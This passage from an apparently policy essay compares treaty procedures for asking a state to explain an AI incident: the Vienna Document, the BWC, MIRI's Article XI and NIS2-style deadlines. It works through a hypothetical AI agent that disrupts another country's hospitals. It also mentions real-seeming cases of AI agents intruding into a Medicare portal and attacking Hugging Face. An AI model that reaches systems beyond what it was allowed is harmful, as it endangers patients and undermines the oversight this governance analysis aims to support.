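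Some analysts have suggested adapting the Vienna Document to military AI. Several of its measures would transfer fairly easily. States could exchange yearly summaries of their rules for autonomous weapons, demonstrate new types to one another, and name contact points for incidents. The Document's thresholds are harder to adapt. Participants must announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves, for example, 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. Foreign observers cannot count software as they count troops or tanks, and software has no "normal peacetime location" to leave. The right to ask for an explanation would have to depend on visible effects, such as an autonomous vehicle crossing a border or an automated system firing without warning. China does not belong to the OSCE, so it would need to join a new agreement.

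Other analysts have proposed rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, based on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Under that agreement, naval officers from both sides met every year to review recent incidents in private. An annual meeting could not stop an incident in progress, but it would let officers ask about small malfunctions that no minister would raise, and they might notice a pattern before anyone was killed.

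UNIDIR, the UN institute that studied the Article V consultations, has also worked on confidence-building measures for AI, which are voluntary steps that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. It began by listing the risks, separating failures of the technology from its effects on international security, such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Requests for clarification would help most with miscalculation, because one government can correct another's mistake about what happened. They would do little to stop AI weapons from spreading.

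Separate civilian and military procedures leave a gap when an incident involves both. Suppose a laboratory in state A was testing its AI agent for the defence ministry when the agent reached civilian hospitals in state B. A could tell B's health officials that the matter was military and B's generals that no armed forces were involved. The states could close this gap by choosing the procedure according to who was harmed. Harm to civilian hospitals would then always come under the civilian procedure, and A could withhold the military details but would still have to answer.

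### The hospitals under four designs

Suppose the agent disrupts the hospitals from 02:00 to 09:30 on a Monday, and a request reaches A, or whoever must forward it, at noon. The table compares the four designs for this case, assuming the Vienna Document's procedure is extended to cover civilian laboratories.

| Design | Who may ask | Deadlines | Who judges the answer | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
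| Bilateral channel, as the US and China have described theirs | Either of the two governments | None published | The government that asked | Nothing published |
| Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention's rules | Any party | Informal meeting within 30 days and formal meeting within 60; none for the answer | Each government, then all parties by consensus | A report, and possibly a complaint to the UN Security Council |
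| Vienna Document procedure | Any participating state | 48 hours for the answer, then up to 48 for each of two meetings | Each government, then a meeting by consensus | Recommendations, if nobody objects |
| MIRI's Article XI | Any party | 36 hours to acknowledge and 5 days to clarify; none for the ruling | The Executive Council | Inspection, restrictions, sanctions or protective actions |

With a bilateral channel to A, B might hear something on Monday afternoon. B's duty officer could pass on the addresses and times of the traffic, and A's officer could telephone the laboratory. But A could refuse to discuss the traffic. C and D would have no channel to A and would depend on what B chose to tell them. A might offer B a full explanation on condition that B kept it secret, and B might accept because its own hospitals would then be safe. If A and B were any countries but the United States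 and China, they would first have to set up a channel or ask one of those two to pass on the question.

Under the biological convention's rules, B, C and D could make a joint request, and every party could attend the meeting. D would be joined by more states than under any of the other designs. The formal meeting might open as late as the ninth week, long after the emergency had ended. This delay could give the laboratory time to finish a proper investigation, so that the experts would have a real report to criticise. However, A would not have to bring a report and could block any conclusion.

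Under the Vienna Document's timetable, A would answer by noon on Wednesday, a meeting with A would follow by noon on Friday, and all the participating states would meet by noon on Sunday. Every participating state would receive the request and the answer. Hospitals elsewhere could then search their own systems for the agent, but dozens of governments would also learn of an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, and one of them might exploit it. The request and answer should therefore describe the flaw only in general terms, while technical staff send the details to those who can fix it. If A did not answer, the other states could do no more under the procedure than meet and complain.

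MIRI's clause would require A to acknowledge the request by midnight on Tuesday and clarify the matter by noon on Saturday. If B could link the hospitals to a suspected breach of the training limits, and A were a country that neither the United States nor China wanted to protect, inspectors might be inside the laboratory by the middle of the following week. No other design here offers anything comparable. If A were the United States or China, B would probably get nothing beyond Saturday's letter. If the agent came from a permitted but badly configured model, B would have no claim to take to the Council.

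The hospitals could find out on the Monday whether the agent was still active only through a bilateral channel with people on duty. C and D could get the same benefit if the agreement gave every party a contact with people on duty and required A to send all the injured states the same answer.

### Deadlines and the speed of an incident

An agent can finish its work before a diplomat has read the first report of it. The intrusion into the Medicare portal took place within about an hour, so even a reply within the Vienna Document's 48 hours would have come too late to interrupt it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and nobody outside knew of it until it was over.

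No government is known to have asked the United States for an explanation when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but the dates suggest roughly what an answer could have included by each deadline.

| Deadline, counted from 16 July | Date | What OpenAI had established by then |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document answer, 48 hours | 18 July | Nothing about its own part in the attack |
| MIRI clarification, 5 days | 21 July | That its agents were probably responsible, which it had found the day before |
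| Chemical Weapons Convention answer, 10 days | 26 July | The probable culprit, with most of the investigation still to come |
| Biological convention's formal meeting, 60 days | 14 September | Its own technical report and METR's review, both published on 26 August |

A question might have sped up the search, because OpenAI would have known where to look. But after two days, an honest answer could easily have been that no American company knew anything about the attack, which would have been wrong. A short deadline creates a new suspicion if B must then decide whether A lied or just answered too early.

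Intergovernmental bodies can also blame the wrong party. On 11 March 2004, hours after the train bombings in Madrid, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution that blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, as the Spanish government had insisted. The bombers were Islamist extremists. The Council could have condemned the attack just as strongly without naming a culprit.

A very short deadline also makes silence less informative. In the earlier example, B starts with a 30 per cent suspicion and a refusal raises it to 63 per cent. If a 48-hour limit halves the share of governments that manage a detailed answer, from 80 to 40 per cent of innocent ones and from 20 to 10 per cent of guilty ones, then 42 innocent and 27 guilty governments out of 100 miss the deadline. A missed deadline therefore raises B's suspicion only to 39 per cent.

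The engineers who can explain an agent are usually the ones who have to stop it. A government that demanded a written account on the first night would take them away from that work. Domestic law may also allow more time than the treaty. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under MIRI's clause, A might have to answer other governments ten days before a laboratory had to report to the authorities.

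These objections apply mainly to questions about cause and blame; A can often answer questions about containment within hours. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already requires companies and public bodies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. If A imposed the same timetable on its laboratories, counted from when they received B's request, it could forward each report as it came in. The first might contain only a telephone number and a note that the investigation was continuing, but B would know whom to call if the hospitals went down again that night.
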